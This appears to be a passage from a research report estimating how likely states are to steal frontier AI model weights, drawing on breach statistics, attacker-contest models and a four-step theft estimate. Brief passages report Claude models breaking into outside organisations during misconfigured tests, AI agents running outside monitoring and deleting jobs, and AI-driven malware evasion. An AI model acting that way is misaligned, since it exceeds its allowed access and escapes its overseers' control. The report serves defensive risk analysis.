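The studies disagree partly because they counted different breaches. The 2019 study looked at hacks separately and found that those above 10,000 items increased by 8% a year and those above 1 million by 19%. Edwards and colleagues grouped hacks with insider theft and card fraud, which made up 40% of their malicious breaches, and their data stopped two years earlier. They also found no trend in breaches of at least 500,000 items, but they had only 93 malicious breaches of that size. The 2019 result is more relevant to hacking, though none of these studies separates state hackers from criminals.

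Edwards and colleagues also showed that chance can easily look like a trend. A security company had reported that the number of breaches rose 62% in one year. In simulations where the underlying risk never changed, a rise of that size appeared in 14% of year-to-year comparisons.

The choice between a Pareto and a log-normal distribution matters less than it may seem. In a log-normal distribution, the logarithms of the sizes follow a bell curve, so the average is finite, but it can still be far from the typical case. The parameters that Edwards and colleagues fitted to malicious breaches imply an average of about 680,000 items, more than 200 times the median of 3,141. They also note that the two distributions look the same over the largest breaches alone.

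Estimates of the largest possible loss are even less reliable. In 2015, Wheatley and colleagues put the maximum at about 200 million items and expected it to grow by half within five years, but the data in the 2019 study include a breach of 3 billion items.

Valuable designs and model weights can't be measured by counting items, so these exponents don't apply to them. But North Korea's cryptocurrency thefts are similarly uneven. When losses are this uneven, an analyst should report the median loss and the chance of exceeding a stated amount, such as $1 billion, and be wary of any average.

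### Counting campaigns as the independent events

The number of victims also varies greatly from one campaign to the next. In Wheatley and colleagues' data, the variance of the number of hacks in each six-month period was 2 to 3.5 times the average. In a Poisson model, the variance and the average are equal. A ratio of 3.5 makes the standard error 1.9 times the Poisson value.

Edwards and colleagues found the same excess variation in daily counts. They suggested that a negative binomial distribution fits the counts because underlying rates differ between organisations and between attackers. A Poisson model with gamma-distributed rates produces this distribution. Some of the clustering could also come from the timing of announcements, since companies may prefer to announce breaches on Fridays or before holidays.

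A breach at a shared supplier can be counted once or many times. In 2017 hackers broke into a reservation system run by Sabre, a travel technology company. According to Avanzi and colleagues, the Privacy Rights Clearinghouse database records this as one breach, while the state registers list a separate breach for each affected company. They argue for counting each company separately, because each one suffered a loss.

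The analyst should count victims to estimate the average risk to a firm, but treat campaigns as the independent events when estimating the uncertainty around that average. The technology cohort had five footholds in 100 firm-years. If the footholds were independent, the 95% interval for the yearly rate would be 1.6% to 11.7%. But they came from as few as three campaigns. The 95% interval for three events is 0.6 to 8.8 campaigns over the cohort's five years. At an average of 1.7 footholds per campaign, the yearly rate could be from 1.0% to 14.6%.

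Even this interval is too narrow, because the next campaign could produce far more than 1.7 footholds. Suppose nine campaigns hit one firm each and a tenth hits 91. The average is ten victims per campaign, but an analyst who saw only the first nine would estimate one. The analyst would then underestimate the number of victims per year tenfold, even with a correct count of campaigns.

### How well forecasts have performed

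Some published forecasts can be checked against later breaches. In September 2015, Edwards and colleagues put the chance of an American breach of at least 80 million records at 9.8% within one year and 25.7% within three. The largest breach in their data had 130 million records. The dataset that Wheatley and colleagues collected in the spring of 2018 includes breaches of 145.5 million and 3 billion items, so at least one breach of the forecast size almost certainly became public within three years. Events with a 25.7% probability should happen about a quarter of the time, so this outcome doesn't show that the forecast was wrong.

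Wheatley and colleagues forecast the total number of items that hackers would steal in the United States in the second half of 2018. Their median was 0.5 billion, with a 10% chance of more than 5.4 billion. The observed total, still incomplete in May 2019, was about 4.5 billion, nine times the median, although they describe it as close to the median. The outcome fell within the forecast's range, but a range that wide would be of limited use to someone setting a budget.

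Other systems try to predict which organisations will be hit. *Forecasting Cybersecurity Incidents Using Geopolitical Data and Large Language Models* (Fesenko, Harel and colleagues, 2026) describes one built from a database of more than 15,700 publicly reported incidents. For each organisation, the system searches up to nine months of news articles and podcast transcripts for passages on topics such as recent controversies or conflicts involving the organisation's country. A language model turns these passages into numbers, and a classifier uses them to score the risk of an incident in the next 30 days. The tests used incidents from 2024 and 2025, after the language model's training data ended.

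The researchers measured accuracy by the chance that a randomly chosen victim scores higher than a randomly chosen non-victim. Guessing would give 50%.

| Information used | Accuracy, next 30 days |
|---|---|
| News and podcasts only | 71.4% |
| Signs of poor network security, with the 2015 method of Liu and colleagues | 74.4% |
| The same signs, with an improved classifier | 77.5% |
| Text and network signs combined, with country-level event data | 81.3% |

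Over a one-year horizon, the combined system scored 78.6%. The text-only version caught a larger share of incidents caused by states and political activists than of those caused by criminals, probably because criminals pick targets more opportunistically. News coverage is therefore a promising source for judging when a state might attack. However, the incidents include attacks that only take a website offline, and undiscovered thefts count as non-events.

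The system's scores are not yearly probabilities. Victims made up 42% of the records that Fesenko and colleagues used, a far higher share than in any real group of firms over 30 days. Suppose a system flags 70% of future victims and 20% of other organisations. If 42% of all the organisations were future victims, 72% of those flagged would be too. If only 1% were, about 3% of those flagged would be. A system could therefore rank firms well by risk and still greatly overstate the risk of each one.

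Nobody has run a comparable test for state theft of prized assets, and one would take a long time. Suppose one forecaster puts the yearly rate for a group of 20 firms at 1% per firm and another puts it at 3%. Over five years, the chance of at most one theft would be 74% if the first is right and 20% if the second is. If only one theft in five became known, the chance of at most one known theft would be 98% or 88%, so the public record would probably not show which forecaster was right.

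## How targeting grows with the value of the asset

Forecasts of theft are also hard to test over several years because the asset may be worth much more by the end. A rate calculated from past firm-years reflects the attacks that states thought worthwhile at the time. If the asset becomes more valuable, those states may assign more people to it, and others may start targeting it, as several did with vaccine research in 2020. This may be happening with AI. According to The Record's *FBI warns of adversaries using AI in influence campaigns, cyberattacks*, a senior FBI official said foreign actors were increasingly targeting American companies. When an asset's value is rising, including older years can make the estimate worse.

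### A simple contest

A simple model gives a rough idea of how much the risk could grow. An attacker spends effort e, at a cost of c per unit, to win an asset worth V to them. Against a defence of strength s, they succeed with probability e / (e + s). Economists call this formula the Tullock contest function. *Move Over, Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026) traces it to research on rent-seeking (spending money to win privileges) and describes it as well suited to cybersecurity investment problems.

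One more unit of effort adds Vs / (e + s)² to the attacker's expected gain and c to the cost. The attacker does best where the two are equal, which gives

best effort = √(Vs/c) − s, and success = 1 − √(cs/V).

If V is below cs, even the first unit of effort costs more than its expected return, so the attacker does not attack.

| Value of the prize | Attacker's best effort | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
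| cs or less | None | 0% |
| 2cs | 0.4s | 29% |
| 4cs | s | 50% |
| 16cs | 3s | 75% |
| 64cs | 7s | 88% |

When the prize rises from 4cs to 16cs, the attacker's effort triples and its chance of success rises from 50% to 75%. If the firm also makes its defence four times as strong, the chance of success stays at 50%. Strengthening the defence that much may be hard. Gupta, in *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers*, reports that better protection for AI models would involve cutting systems off from outside networks and limiting employees' access, which could slow development.

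Suppose the prize starts at half of cs and doubles every year, while the defence stays the same and one state decides each year whether to attack. The yearly chance of theft over the first five years is 0%, 0%, 29%, 50% and 65%, an average of 29%. In the sixth year it is 75%, so an analyst who relied on the five-year average would greatly underestimate the risk.

A past theft rate alone isn't enough to predict how quickly the risk would rise with the asset's value. Two firms could each have had a rate of 2.5% a year for different reasons. A state attacks the first firm every year but barely finds it worthwhile, so each attack has a 2.5% chance of success. It attacks the second firm only once in 20 years, with a 50% chance of success. If both assets double in value, the first firm's rate rises to 31%, while the second firm's rises to only 3.2% unless the state also attacks it more often.

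The number of attacks can also mislead, because attackers may respond to a stronger defence, up to a point, by putting in more effort. If the prize is worth 16cs and the firm quadruples its defence, the attacker's optimal effort rises by a third while the chance of success falls from 75% to 50%. A security team could then see more hostile activity in a year when the firm was safer.

*Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (Ebel and Mitra, 2022) treats an attack as a series of independent attempts, and the attacker chooses how many to make. If each attempt has a 5% chance of success and the prize is worth 40 times the cost of an attempt, the attacker does best with about 14 attempts, which give a 51% chance of success overall. If the prize is four times as valuable, the best number is about 41, and the chance is 88%. Quadrupling the prize roughly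 triples effort in both this model and the contest model, but it cuts the attacker's chance of failure to a quarter of its earlier level in this model and only to half in the contest model.

Neither model can produce a base rate, because outsiders don't know what a state would pay for an asset and there is no agreed unit for measuring defence. The models are more useful for judging whether a past rate is likely to be too high or too low.

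### Tiers, budgets and penalties

A state probably gives each target a priority and assigns a team to match, rather than adjusting its effort smoothly as both models assume. The steps in effort could be large, since under RAND's grades an OC4 operation costs up to $10 million and a top-priority OC5 operation up to $1 billion.

The table applies the contest formula to a firm whose defence gives a $30 million operation an even chance of success. In the third column, the state can choose only an operation at the full budget of OC3 ($1 million), OC4 or OC5.

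| Value of the asset to the state | Best grade | Success with fixed grades | Success with smooth effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| $35 million | OC3 | 3% | 7% |
| $100 million | OC4 | 25% | 45% |
| $1 billion | OC4 | 25% | 83% |
| $1.5 billion | OC5 | 97% | 86% |

With fixed grades, the chance of success stays at 25% as the asset's value rises from $100 million to $1 billion, then jumps to 97% at $1.5 billion. A firm whose asset was approaching that jump could have a stable record for years and get no warning from it. Real operations can cost any amount between these budgets, so the true chance is probably somewhere between the figures in the last two columns.

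States also have a limited number of skilled people. MERICS (2023), a German research institute that studies China, found that Chinese hackers concentrate on a fairly small number of high-value targets and reuse the same exploits against different kinds of target, as one would expect if skilled staff were scarce. China can use contractors such as i-Soon to expand ordinary operations, but adding OC5 teams may be much harder.

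When teams are scarce, a firm's rank matters as well as its value. If a state has five top teams and eight firms are worth attacking, doubling the value of all eight assets leaves the same five firms under attack. But a firm that moves from sixth place to fifth could face its first serious campaign even if its asset has barely changed in value. In *The Adversarial Discount*, Bono (2026) argues that attackers choose the best combination of value and weakness, so part of a firm's defence spending only diverts them to another firm. The argument seems reasonable, though Bono presents it as a conjecture.

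More than one state may want the asset. If it is worth 4cs to one state and 0.8cs to another, only the first attacks, with a 50% chance of success. If the value doubles for both, the first state's chance of success rises to 65%, and the second state also attacks, with a 21% chance of success. If the attacks are independent, the firm then has a 72% chance of losing the asset to at least one of them.

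By contrast, penalties that apply to any attack, such as sanctions, protect less valuable targets first. After accounting for its effort, the attacker in the contest model expects to gain cs from a prize worth 4cs and 9cs from a prize worth 16cs. If attacking at all brings an expected penalty of 4cs, the state should leave the first prize alone but still go after the second with as much effort as before.

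In *Why Steal Model Weights?*, Banerjee suspects that a state would get many chances to steal model weights, because security is hard. But Banerjee notes that AI developers might tighten security so much after one theft that the state gets no second chance, and that publishing a stolen model would harm the state's diplomatic relations.

### Did the 2015 agreement reduce commercial hacking?

In September 2015 the United States and China agreed not to conduct or knowingly support hacking that steals intellectual property to give companies a competitive advantage. Burke (2021) writes in *The Obama-Xi Summit and the Prospects for a Global Norm* that, after the 2014 charges against PLA officers, the American government was reportedly preparing sanctions by August 2015 against Chinese companies that had benefited from theft. The agreement did not restrict spying for national security, and neither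 leader said how to distinguish it from commercial spying.

The best-known evidence on its effect is FireEye's *Redline Drawn* (2016), which reviewed 72 suspected Chinese groups from early 2013 to mid-2016. FireEye saw more than 70 successful compromises in April 2014, 40 in July 2015 and fewer than five in May 2016, according to Dark Reading's *China Still Successfully Hacking US, But Less*.

Nearly half of that fall had happened by July 2015, two months before the agreement. According to NDTV, the steepest drop came in the summer leading up to it. The agreement can't have caused that early fall, but the threat of sanctions could have. FireEye also pointed to China's military reforms, a crackdown on officials who used state resources for their own purposes, and the public exposure of Chinese hacking.

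Part of the fall could reflect hackers becoming harder to detect. Burke mentions the view that China wanted its hackers to become more sophisticated and less noisy anyway. But if the true number of compromises had stayed the same, the share FireEye detected would have had to fall about fourteenfold in two years. That seems too large a drop for better concealment alone to explain, so compromises by the groups FireEye could see probably did decline.

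Hackers kept attacking some targets despite the decline. FireEye observed 13 groups breaking into corporate networks in the United States, Europe and Japan between September 2015 and June 2016. FedScoop reported that FireEye's analysts had found signs of at least one of these groups at semiconductor manufacturers, where the aim was to steal intellectual property. CrowdStrike had reported attacks on several American firms within three weeks of the agreement. Seven were in technology or pharmaceuticals, according to TechZone360's *Nation-State Hacking Becomes the Norm*, and the hackers kept trying to get back in after repeated failures.

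This pattern is consistent with a penalty that deters attacks on less valuable targets first. If a state stops attacking 90 of its 100 targets and continues with the 10 it wants most, the total falls by 90% while the risk to those 10 stays the same. An analyst who applied the overall decline FireEye reported to a chipmaker could therefore have greatly understated the chipmaker's risk. The American think tank CNAS (2018) found fairly limited evidence of obvious violations but expected priority targets to keep facing intrusions from more capable hackers.

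The US Trade Representative, the office that handles American trade policy, described a much worse situation the same year. According to Tax Notes, the office reported that China's theft had become more frequent and sophisticated over the previous five years, with a noticeable increase since 2017. FreightWaves' *USTR* quotes a passage that dates an increase from March 2018. FireEye's figures stop in 2016, so they are compatible with an increase after 2017, but they conflict with a steady rise over the full five years unless FireEye missed most of the hacking. The office also used the report to justify tariffs on China, which gave it a reason to stress the increase.

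Even if the agreement worked for a while, it may offer little protection to AI developers. Burke points out that Chinese leaders may regard stealing technology with both civilian and military uses as a matter of national security, which the agreement does not cover. Advanced AI models have both kinds of use.

### Do hackers follow industrial plans?

China's five-year plans name industries the government wants to develop, so they offer another way to test whether hackers target more valuable assets. In CIO's *China's next five-year plan offers preview of cybersecurity targets*, a CrowdStrike executive calls one plan "effectively a road-map" of China's targets. The Strategist's *Wondering where China’s cyber effort will go next?* argues that sustained spying on aerospace, healthcare, advanced manufacturing and semiconductors followed plans that favoured those industries, though it accepts that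 the link is not always explicit.

In one set of intrusions covered by *Repository of Cases*, from the Australian think tank ASPI, hackers attacked 16 information technology organisations, 13 of them between 2010 and 2012. ASPI suggests a possible link to the plan for 2011 to 2015. But the plan did not begin until 2011, and most attacks on other kinds of organisation in the set also seem to have come after 2010, so the timing could reflect a general increase in hacking, or better detection.

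Plans also cover so much of the economy that many matches would happen by chance. If 60% of eligible firms belong to industries in the plan, about 60% of randomly chosen victims would too. If 70% of actual victims do, firms in those industries faced only about 1.6 times the risk of other firms. A difference-in-differences comparison with industries outside the plan would be a better test.

If investigators blame China for a hack partly because the victim's industry appears in China's plan, the data are bound to show that China attacks such industries, and the argument becomes circular. MERICS's *Here to stay* calls a match with a government's known goals the weakest basis for attribution, and it counts only hacks that several independent sources had linked to China on other grounds as well.

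These studies make it plausible that official priorities influence targeting, but they don't show how much a firm's yearly risk rises when a government adds its industry to a plan.

### Cheaper ways to get the same thing

A stolen asset is worth only as much as it adds to what the state could get without stealing it. Suppose a model's weights are worth 16cs to a state with no alternative. If a free model provides three-quarters of that value, the state gains only 4cs from stealing the weights, and the chance of theft falls from 75% to 50%. If the free model provides 95%, the gain drops below cs and the state does not attack.

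Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, are one such alternative. Banerjee argues that if they are only a couple of months behind the best models, stealing the best ones adds little. He thinks an unreleased model could be worth much more, especially if it speeds up AI research. Hiring a developer's engineers is another alternative, but it brings in know-how, not the weights.

The third is distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (September 2026), the NSA, CISA and FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of doing this. The agencies allege that the companies extracted billions of tokens from American models through millions of requests, and that this cut the time and cost of developing their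 own. They describe the campaigns as "likely with Chinese government awareness", which is a weaker claim than saying the government ordered them.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has made similar claims. The Straits Times' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) reports that the company said Alibaba was responsible for more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026, made from over 3,500 accounts that Anthropic called fraudulent.

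A Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson urged the United States not to make "unfounded accusations or smears" and attributed China's progress to its own technological strength, according to AP's *China hits back at US claims of ‘malicious’ AI distillation*. At least one detail in the advisory also looks wrong. It lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but Anthropic released that model in late September 2025.

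Distillation doesn't belong in a count of intrusions, because it uses a service that the developer offers to customers, even if it breaks the terms of use. Its effect on the risk of theft is unclear. Companies that can copy much of a model's behaviour this way have less need for the weights, but the scale of the alleged campaigns suggests that these companies strongly want the underlying capability.

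Blocking distillation could also make theft more attractive. If countermeasures cut the value of copying from three-quarters of the original to half, the prize in the earlier example would double from 4cs to 8cs, and the chance of theft would rise from 50% to 65%. Companies can't distil a model they can't query, so distillation does little to reduce the incentive to steal an unreleased one.

### When attacks become cheaper

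A fall in the cost of attacking has the same effect on the chance of success as a rise in the value of the prize. Suppose a prize is worth 4cs and c then falls by three quarters. The attacker's effort triples and the chance of success rises from 50% to 75%, while total spending on the attack falls by a quarter.

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to spy on about 30 organisations, including technology firms and government agencies. According to Fox Business' *Chinese hackers weaponize Anthropic's AI in first autonomous cyberattack targeting global organizations*, the AI did 80% to 90% of the work, and people stepped in for only a few decisions. If labour were the only cost and AI were free, that would cut the cost of an attack by a factor of five to ten. Under the contest model, a 50% chance of success would then rise to between 78% and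 84%.

The actual campaign had much more modest results. Mint's *Chinese hackers used Anthropic's AI to automate cyberattacks* reports that as many as four of the roughly 30 attempted intrusions succeeded, or about 13%. That is within the 10% to 20% range a Microsoft executive once gave for state attacks in general. The hackers may have used the cheaper labour to attack more organisations instead of working harder on each one. For example, a team that used to break into two of every five targets would double its successes by breaking into four of 30, even though its success rate would fall from 40% to 13%. Anthropic also blocked the hackers' accounts, which may have stopped some attempts early.

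Anthropic was highly confident that the Chinese government backed the campaign, and said it based this judgment on the infrastructure the hackers used and other clues. Homeland Security News Wire's *AI-enabled Intrusions* (2025) reports that Anthropic's technical report did not explain how it made the attribution. China's embassy called the attribution "unfounded speculation".

AI can also weaken the defence itself, because attackers can use it to study and get around whatever the defender has installed. Bono models this effect separately from the lower cost of attacking. The Straits Times describes an example from Anthropic's 2026 report, in which a group resembling Russia's Midnight Blizzard allegedly built a system that detected when security software had flagged its malware and rewrote the code until the software no longer flagged it. Such a system would lower s as well as c in the contest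 model. Defenders can use AI too, and Bono finds that sharing warning signs across systems can offset much of the attacker's advantage.

In December 2026 the New York Times reported that hackers tied to China were suspected of using an AI tool called ARTEX to break into systems at several American agencies. Khaleej Times' *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports* (2026) says these included networks used by the CIA and FBI. Gulf News' *US agency breaches raise alarm*, however, links the suspected use of ARTEX to systems at the FBI and the Agriculture Department, and describes the breach of an unclassified CIA system separately. Investigators had not established whether the hackers obtained anything particularly sensitive.

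The FBI had issued an alert about ARTEX on 13 November. In some cases, intruders using the tool gained privileged access in under three hours. In the alert, the FBI did not link ARTEX to the agency breaches or blame China for them. Microsoft has reported that a China-aligned group used ARTEX against hundreds of organisations, but that doesn't show the same group broke into the agencies. A Chinese embassy spokesperson dismissed the allegations as "politically motivated disinformation". In August the foreign ministry had rejected the American claims about the QScan and QTRouter hacking platforms in similar terms, saying they lacked evidence (Feng 2026, *China rejects US cyber smear*, in the state-run Global Times).

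Republic World's *China-Linked Hackers Target FBI, CIA Networks Using AI-Powered Tool Artex* reports that ARTEX floods its targets with attempts to exploit known, unpatched flaws. That should increase footholds most at organisations that are slow to install updates. A firm that fixes known flaws quickly and keeps its most valuable asset on isolated machines would gain much less protection from further patching. Its risk depends more on whether AI also makes OC4 and OC5 operations cheaper, which none of these reports measures.

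## Applying the evidence to frontier AI developers

Only a handful of companies develop frontier AI, and most have held weights worth stealing for just a few years. An estimate of their risk therefore has to use evidence from other kinds of firms.

### Which firms are comparable?

The table compares AI developers with five candidate reference classes. Most entries are rough judgements about a typical firm.

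| Class and its asset | Portability | Visibility of theft | Copies | Staff with access | Defence | State interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI developers: weights | Terabytes, and running them takes many chips | Low | Several data centres and clouds | About 1,000 | About SL3 | High, probably rising |
| Large cloud firms: signing keys, source code | Very easy to move | Low | Few for keys, many for code | Few for keys, many for code | Strong but uneven | High for years |
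| Chip makers: designs | Easy to move, hard to use without a factory | Low | Shared with suppliers | Large engineering teams | Varies | High |
| Defence contractors: weapon designs | Easy to move, hard to build from | Low, and some cases are classified | Spread across subcontractors | Many, after background checks | Weaker at small suppliers | Constant |
| Cryptocurrency firms: coins | Very easy to move and spend | Very high | Few sets of keys | Few | Varies | Very high for North Korea |
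| Vaccine makers: research data | Easy to move | Low | Shared with universities and regulators | Many researchers | Varies | Jumped in 2020 |

The 1,000 is Dean's 2025 assumption about how many employees at leading American developers could work with the weights in their daily research.

For footholds, large cloud and technology firms are the best match. AI developers have similar office networks, and their engineers use similar tools.

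Cloud firms are also the best match for "asset reached", partly because they run the developers' models. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report lists Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services as places where customers could use its main models. Versions for American national security agencies ran in two classified Amazon clouds. A state might therefore look for a developer's weights at a company that states have already broken into. Four of the five known intrusions in the technology cohort were at Microsoft.

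No class is a good match for "asset taken". Chip makers are probably the closest, because a thief can copy a valuable design unnoticed but needs expensive equipment to use it. However, they have no published theft rate. Cryptocurrency firms have the most complete record of thefts, but coins are far easier to move than weights. Defence contractors attract similar state interest, but a public count would miss their classified losses. Vaccine makers are mainly useful for estimating how many states might start attacking at once.

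### What has happened at AI developers

There is no known public confirmation that a state has stolen a frontier developer's weights. The developers have had other security failures, but these are easy to miscount.

| Event | Date | Who was responsible | What they got |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intrusion into OpenAI's internal messaging | 2023 | Reportedly a private individual | Information about its technology, no weights |
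| Malicious emails to OpenAI staff | 2024 | A suspected Chinese group | Nothing, according to OpenAI |
| Leaks of Anthropic's plans and code | March 2026 | Anthropic, by mistake | Not an intrusion |
| Unauthorised use of Anthropic's Mythos Preview | April 2026 | People with contractor access | Use of the model, no weights |
| Break-ins at outside organisations | From April 2026 | Anthropic's own models | Not an intrusion at Anthropic |

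The essay *Closing the AI Security Gap* describes the 2023 case as a hacker obtaining private information about OpenAI's technology. The case became public only in 2024. It counts as a foothold and a loss of research secrets, but not as a state intrusion unless new evidence links the hacker to a government. In the 2024 case, OpenAI said its defences had stopped malware emails that a group known as SweetSpecter sent to its employees. This counts as an attempt by a suspected state actor, with no foothold.

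Accounts of the April 2026 case differ. *Closing the AI Security Gap* reports that an unauthorised group reached Mythos Preview through a contractor's access on the day Anthropic launched its limited release. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw to get an API key, a credential that lets software use a model remotely, and could access the model for about two weeks. The two accounts may describe one event or two, so an analyst should check before counting both. Anthropic ended the contractors' access within 90 minutes of learning about it, which it could not have done if they had copied the weights.

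Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the break-ins at outside organisations happened during security tests in which a misconfigured test environment let Claude models reach the internet. They don't belong in a count of state intrusions, but they are some evidence about detection. The office of US Representative Casar noted in a letter to Anthropic that the earliest break-in went undetected for about three months. Anthropic began reviewing its records two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure.

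A security blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), describes another case, in which AI agents ran outside automated monitoring on an Anthropic cluster with very sensitive resources. Staff found out only because one agent deleted many jobs, damage that an intruder copying files would have avoided.

Developers may also know about intrusions that haven't been made public. Meserole (2026), in *The AI Security Landscape*, told a congressional subcommittee that the Frontier Model Forum has a private channel for sharing information about threats. The forum is an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta.

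The lack of a confirmed theft is therefore weak evidence about the true rate. Following those four developers from 2023 to 2026 gives about 16 firm-years. With complete records, the rule of three would put the upper bound at 3/16, or 19% a year. If only one theft in ten became known, the bound would be 1.9 thefts per developer per year.

### How well defended the weights are

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below SL3, the RAND security level meant to stop crime syndicates and insiders but not leading states. A Reuters summary in Daily Sabah attributed the rating to two people familiar with the matter and said Reuters could not verify it. Gupta quotes Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied the companies' security, as saying they are "not even fully at Rand SL-3". UDN's *FT：Anthropic、OpenAI系統安全防禦不足 遭大陸駭客入侵風險高* adds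 that security experts blamed costs, competition and too little government involvement. All three articles rely on the same Financial Times story, so they count as one source.

*Closing the AI Security Gap*, written earlier in 2026, independently describes frontier developers' security as broadly equivalent to SL3. It also notes that Anthropic allows only approved software on employees' devices, which is an SL4 measure. A developer can therefore meet parts of one level without fully meeting the level below. Dean thought OpenAI and Anthropic were still at SL2 for their weights in December 2024, so their security may have risen by about one level in two years. But Dean and the Financial Times' sources may have used different standards.

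Anthropic's own statements support the view that a determined state could get past its defences. In its February 2026 report, Anthropic excluded three kinds of attacker from those its current protections, called ASL-3, are meant to stop: state programmes that specifically target Anthropic, about ten other groups with state-level resources, and sophisticated insiders. Until May 2025, the insider exclusion explicitly covered only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", according to Anthropic's record of changes to its safety policy.

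In August, Anthropic again excluded state attackers and said that no frontier developer yet met the higher standard. It also expected the problem to get harder, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*. Developers are adding computing capacity at suppliers whose security varies, and attackers' abilities may improve faster than defences. Tighter customer checks and measures against distillation also make stealing the weights more attractive by comparison.

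These admissions are unusually frank, and Anthropic had little reason to exaggerate its own weakness. The favourable parts deserve more caution. The August report lists ten security controls but redacts the caveats on six of them. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi writes that the August report covers events only up to 15 July 2026, and that the trust that could have requested an outside review had not done so.

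### An estimate in four steps

A theft of weights by hacking can be split into steps:

thefts a year = serious campaigns a year × chance of a foothold × chance of reaching the weights × chance of copying them out.

Here, a serious campaign means an operation of grade OC4 or above that targets one developer's weights. Each probability is conditional on the previous step succeeding.

| Input | Low | Middle | High | Basis |
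|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious campaigns a year | 0.5 | 2 | 6 | Low: no data. Middle: two states, each with RAND's capacity of 100 OC4 operations a year, use 1% on this developer (no data for the 1%). High: the six teams that targeted COVID-19 research in 2020 |
| Chance of a foothold | 15% | 30% | 70% | Low: Microsoft's 10% to 20% for all states. Middle: Microsoft's 32% for Russia, rounded. High: no data |
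| Chance of reaching the weights | 12% | 20% | 40% | Low: the share of NSA implants in full use. Middle: no data. High: two of the five intrusions in the technology cohort |
| Chance of copying them out | 10% | 30% | 80% | No data |
| **Thefts a year** | **0.0009** | **0.036** | **1.3** | |
| **Chance of at least one theft in a year** | **0.09%** | **3.5%** | **74%** | |

In the middle case, if the rate stays at 3.6% a year, the chance of at least one theft over five years is 1 − exp(−0.18), or about 16%. If the rate started at 3.6% and doubled every year, the chance would be 67%.

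Half of the twelve inputs are not based on data, and the others come from different settings. Microsoft's success rates cover all kinds of organisation, and the NSA's 12% applies to machines rather than companies. The 40% is probably too high, because shallow intrusions that went no further are less likely to become public.

The last step, getting the data out, is the most specific to AI. Anthropic limits how fast data can leave its sensitive systems, so that copying terabytes takes longer and is easier to notice. But sending two terabytes in 60 days requires an average of about 0.4 megabytes per second, which could be hard to spot in a data centre with heavy traffic. Hackers have copied large amounts of data before, including 820 gigabytes from a Kazakh telecommunications company and about 900 gigabytes from a Spanish electronics and defence company. The range is so wide because neither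 case shows how often a similar transfer would be stopped at an AI developer.

Better evidence would help most on the number of campaigns and the chance of copying the weights. With the other inputs at their middle values, the yearly rate ranges from 0.9% to 11% depending on the number of campaigns, and from 1.2% to 10% depending on the chance of copying the weights. It ranges only from 2.2% to 7.2% depending on the chance of reaching the weights. A developer can't control how many campaigns states launch, but it can test the copying step by having its own security team try to copy out a dummy file the size of the real weights.

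The highest total is about 1,500 times the lowest, but all four inputs are unlikely to be at the same extreme. Suppose each range has a 90% chance of containing the true value, the errors are independent, and each input follows a log-normal distribution. The ratio between the ends of the combined 90% range is then

exp(√(ln²12 + ln²4.7 + ln²3.3 + ln²8)) ≈ 44,

where 12, 4.7, 3.3 and 8 are the ratios of the high inputs to the low ones. Centred on the middle estimate, the range runs from about 0.5% to 24% a year. It should probably be wider, because the errors are not really independent. A state that wanted the weights badly enough to run six campaigns would also put more people on each one.

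The other sectors have similar rates. The technology cohort's known theft rate was 1% a year, or 6% with the smallest multiplier for hidden cases, and the rate for the ten largest cryptocurrency exchanges was 10.6%. This similarity is weaker evidence than it looks, because one of the estimate's inputs came from the technology cohort, and exchanges differ from AI developers as described above.

RAND's feasibility scores can't fill the gaps in the table, because each one covers a single attack method used against an average technology company. A score could be too high for a developer with better defences, or too low for a whole campaign, since attackers can try several methods. If ten independent methods each had a 20% chance of working, the chance that at least one worked would be 89%. The scores also don't measure how many campaigns a state will launch.

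### Research secrets and insiders

This estimate doesn't cover research secrets, which are far smaller than weights. Dean says stealing secrets takes about a million times less bandwidth than stealing weights, but his figures of one kilobyte for secrets and two terabytes for weights give a ratio of two billion. A limit on outgoing data that stops a thief from copying weights would not stop a one-kilobyte leak.

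Secrets are also in many more places. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list code, documents, messages and people's memories, and identify 44 ways to obtain such knowledge. The experts they consulted thought that attackers at every level, including amateurs, could readily get it through people and weaknesses in how a company works. The hacker who broke into OpenAI in 2023, for example, learned about its technology from the messaging system, and Linwei Ding copied Google's AI secrets without hacking anything.

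The value of stolen algorithmic secrets is hard to compare with that of stolen model weights. "Algorithmic Progress in Language Models" estimates that better algorithms halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. A thief who obtained a year's worth of such improvements could get nearly three times as much effective computing power from the same chips. A single technique would usually provide a much smaller gain. The two kinds of theft also overlap, because stolen weights can reveal some of the methods used to train them.

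Dean assumes that about 0.5% of employees with privileged access to secrets at leading American developers are leaking them to the other side, either as spies or under coercion. With 1,000 such employees, that would mean five people. If each had an independent 0.5% chance of being compromised, the chance that at least one was compromised would be 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰, or 99.3%. With a 0.05% chance each, it would be 39%.

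Dean says the 0.5% is roughly consistent with the rate of spies among the 1,000 most important people on the Manhattan Project. That is a single wartime case with unusually high stakes, and nobody has published a comparable measurement for AI developers. But even if the true figure were a tenth of Dean's, secrets would probably be at much greater risk than weights, for which the middle estimate is 3.6%. Some of the same employees may also have access to the weights, which would add a risk of theft that the four steps leave out.

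### Existing forecasts of theft

Dean also asked security professionals at AI security workshops whether a state would steal a frontier American model before 2030. He reports a "strong consensus" that one would, and treats it as a sign that current security is far from enough to stop a state.

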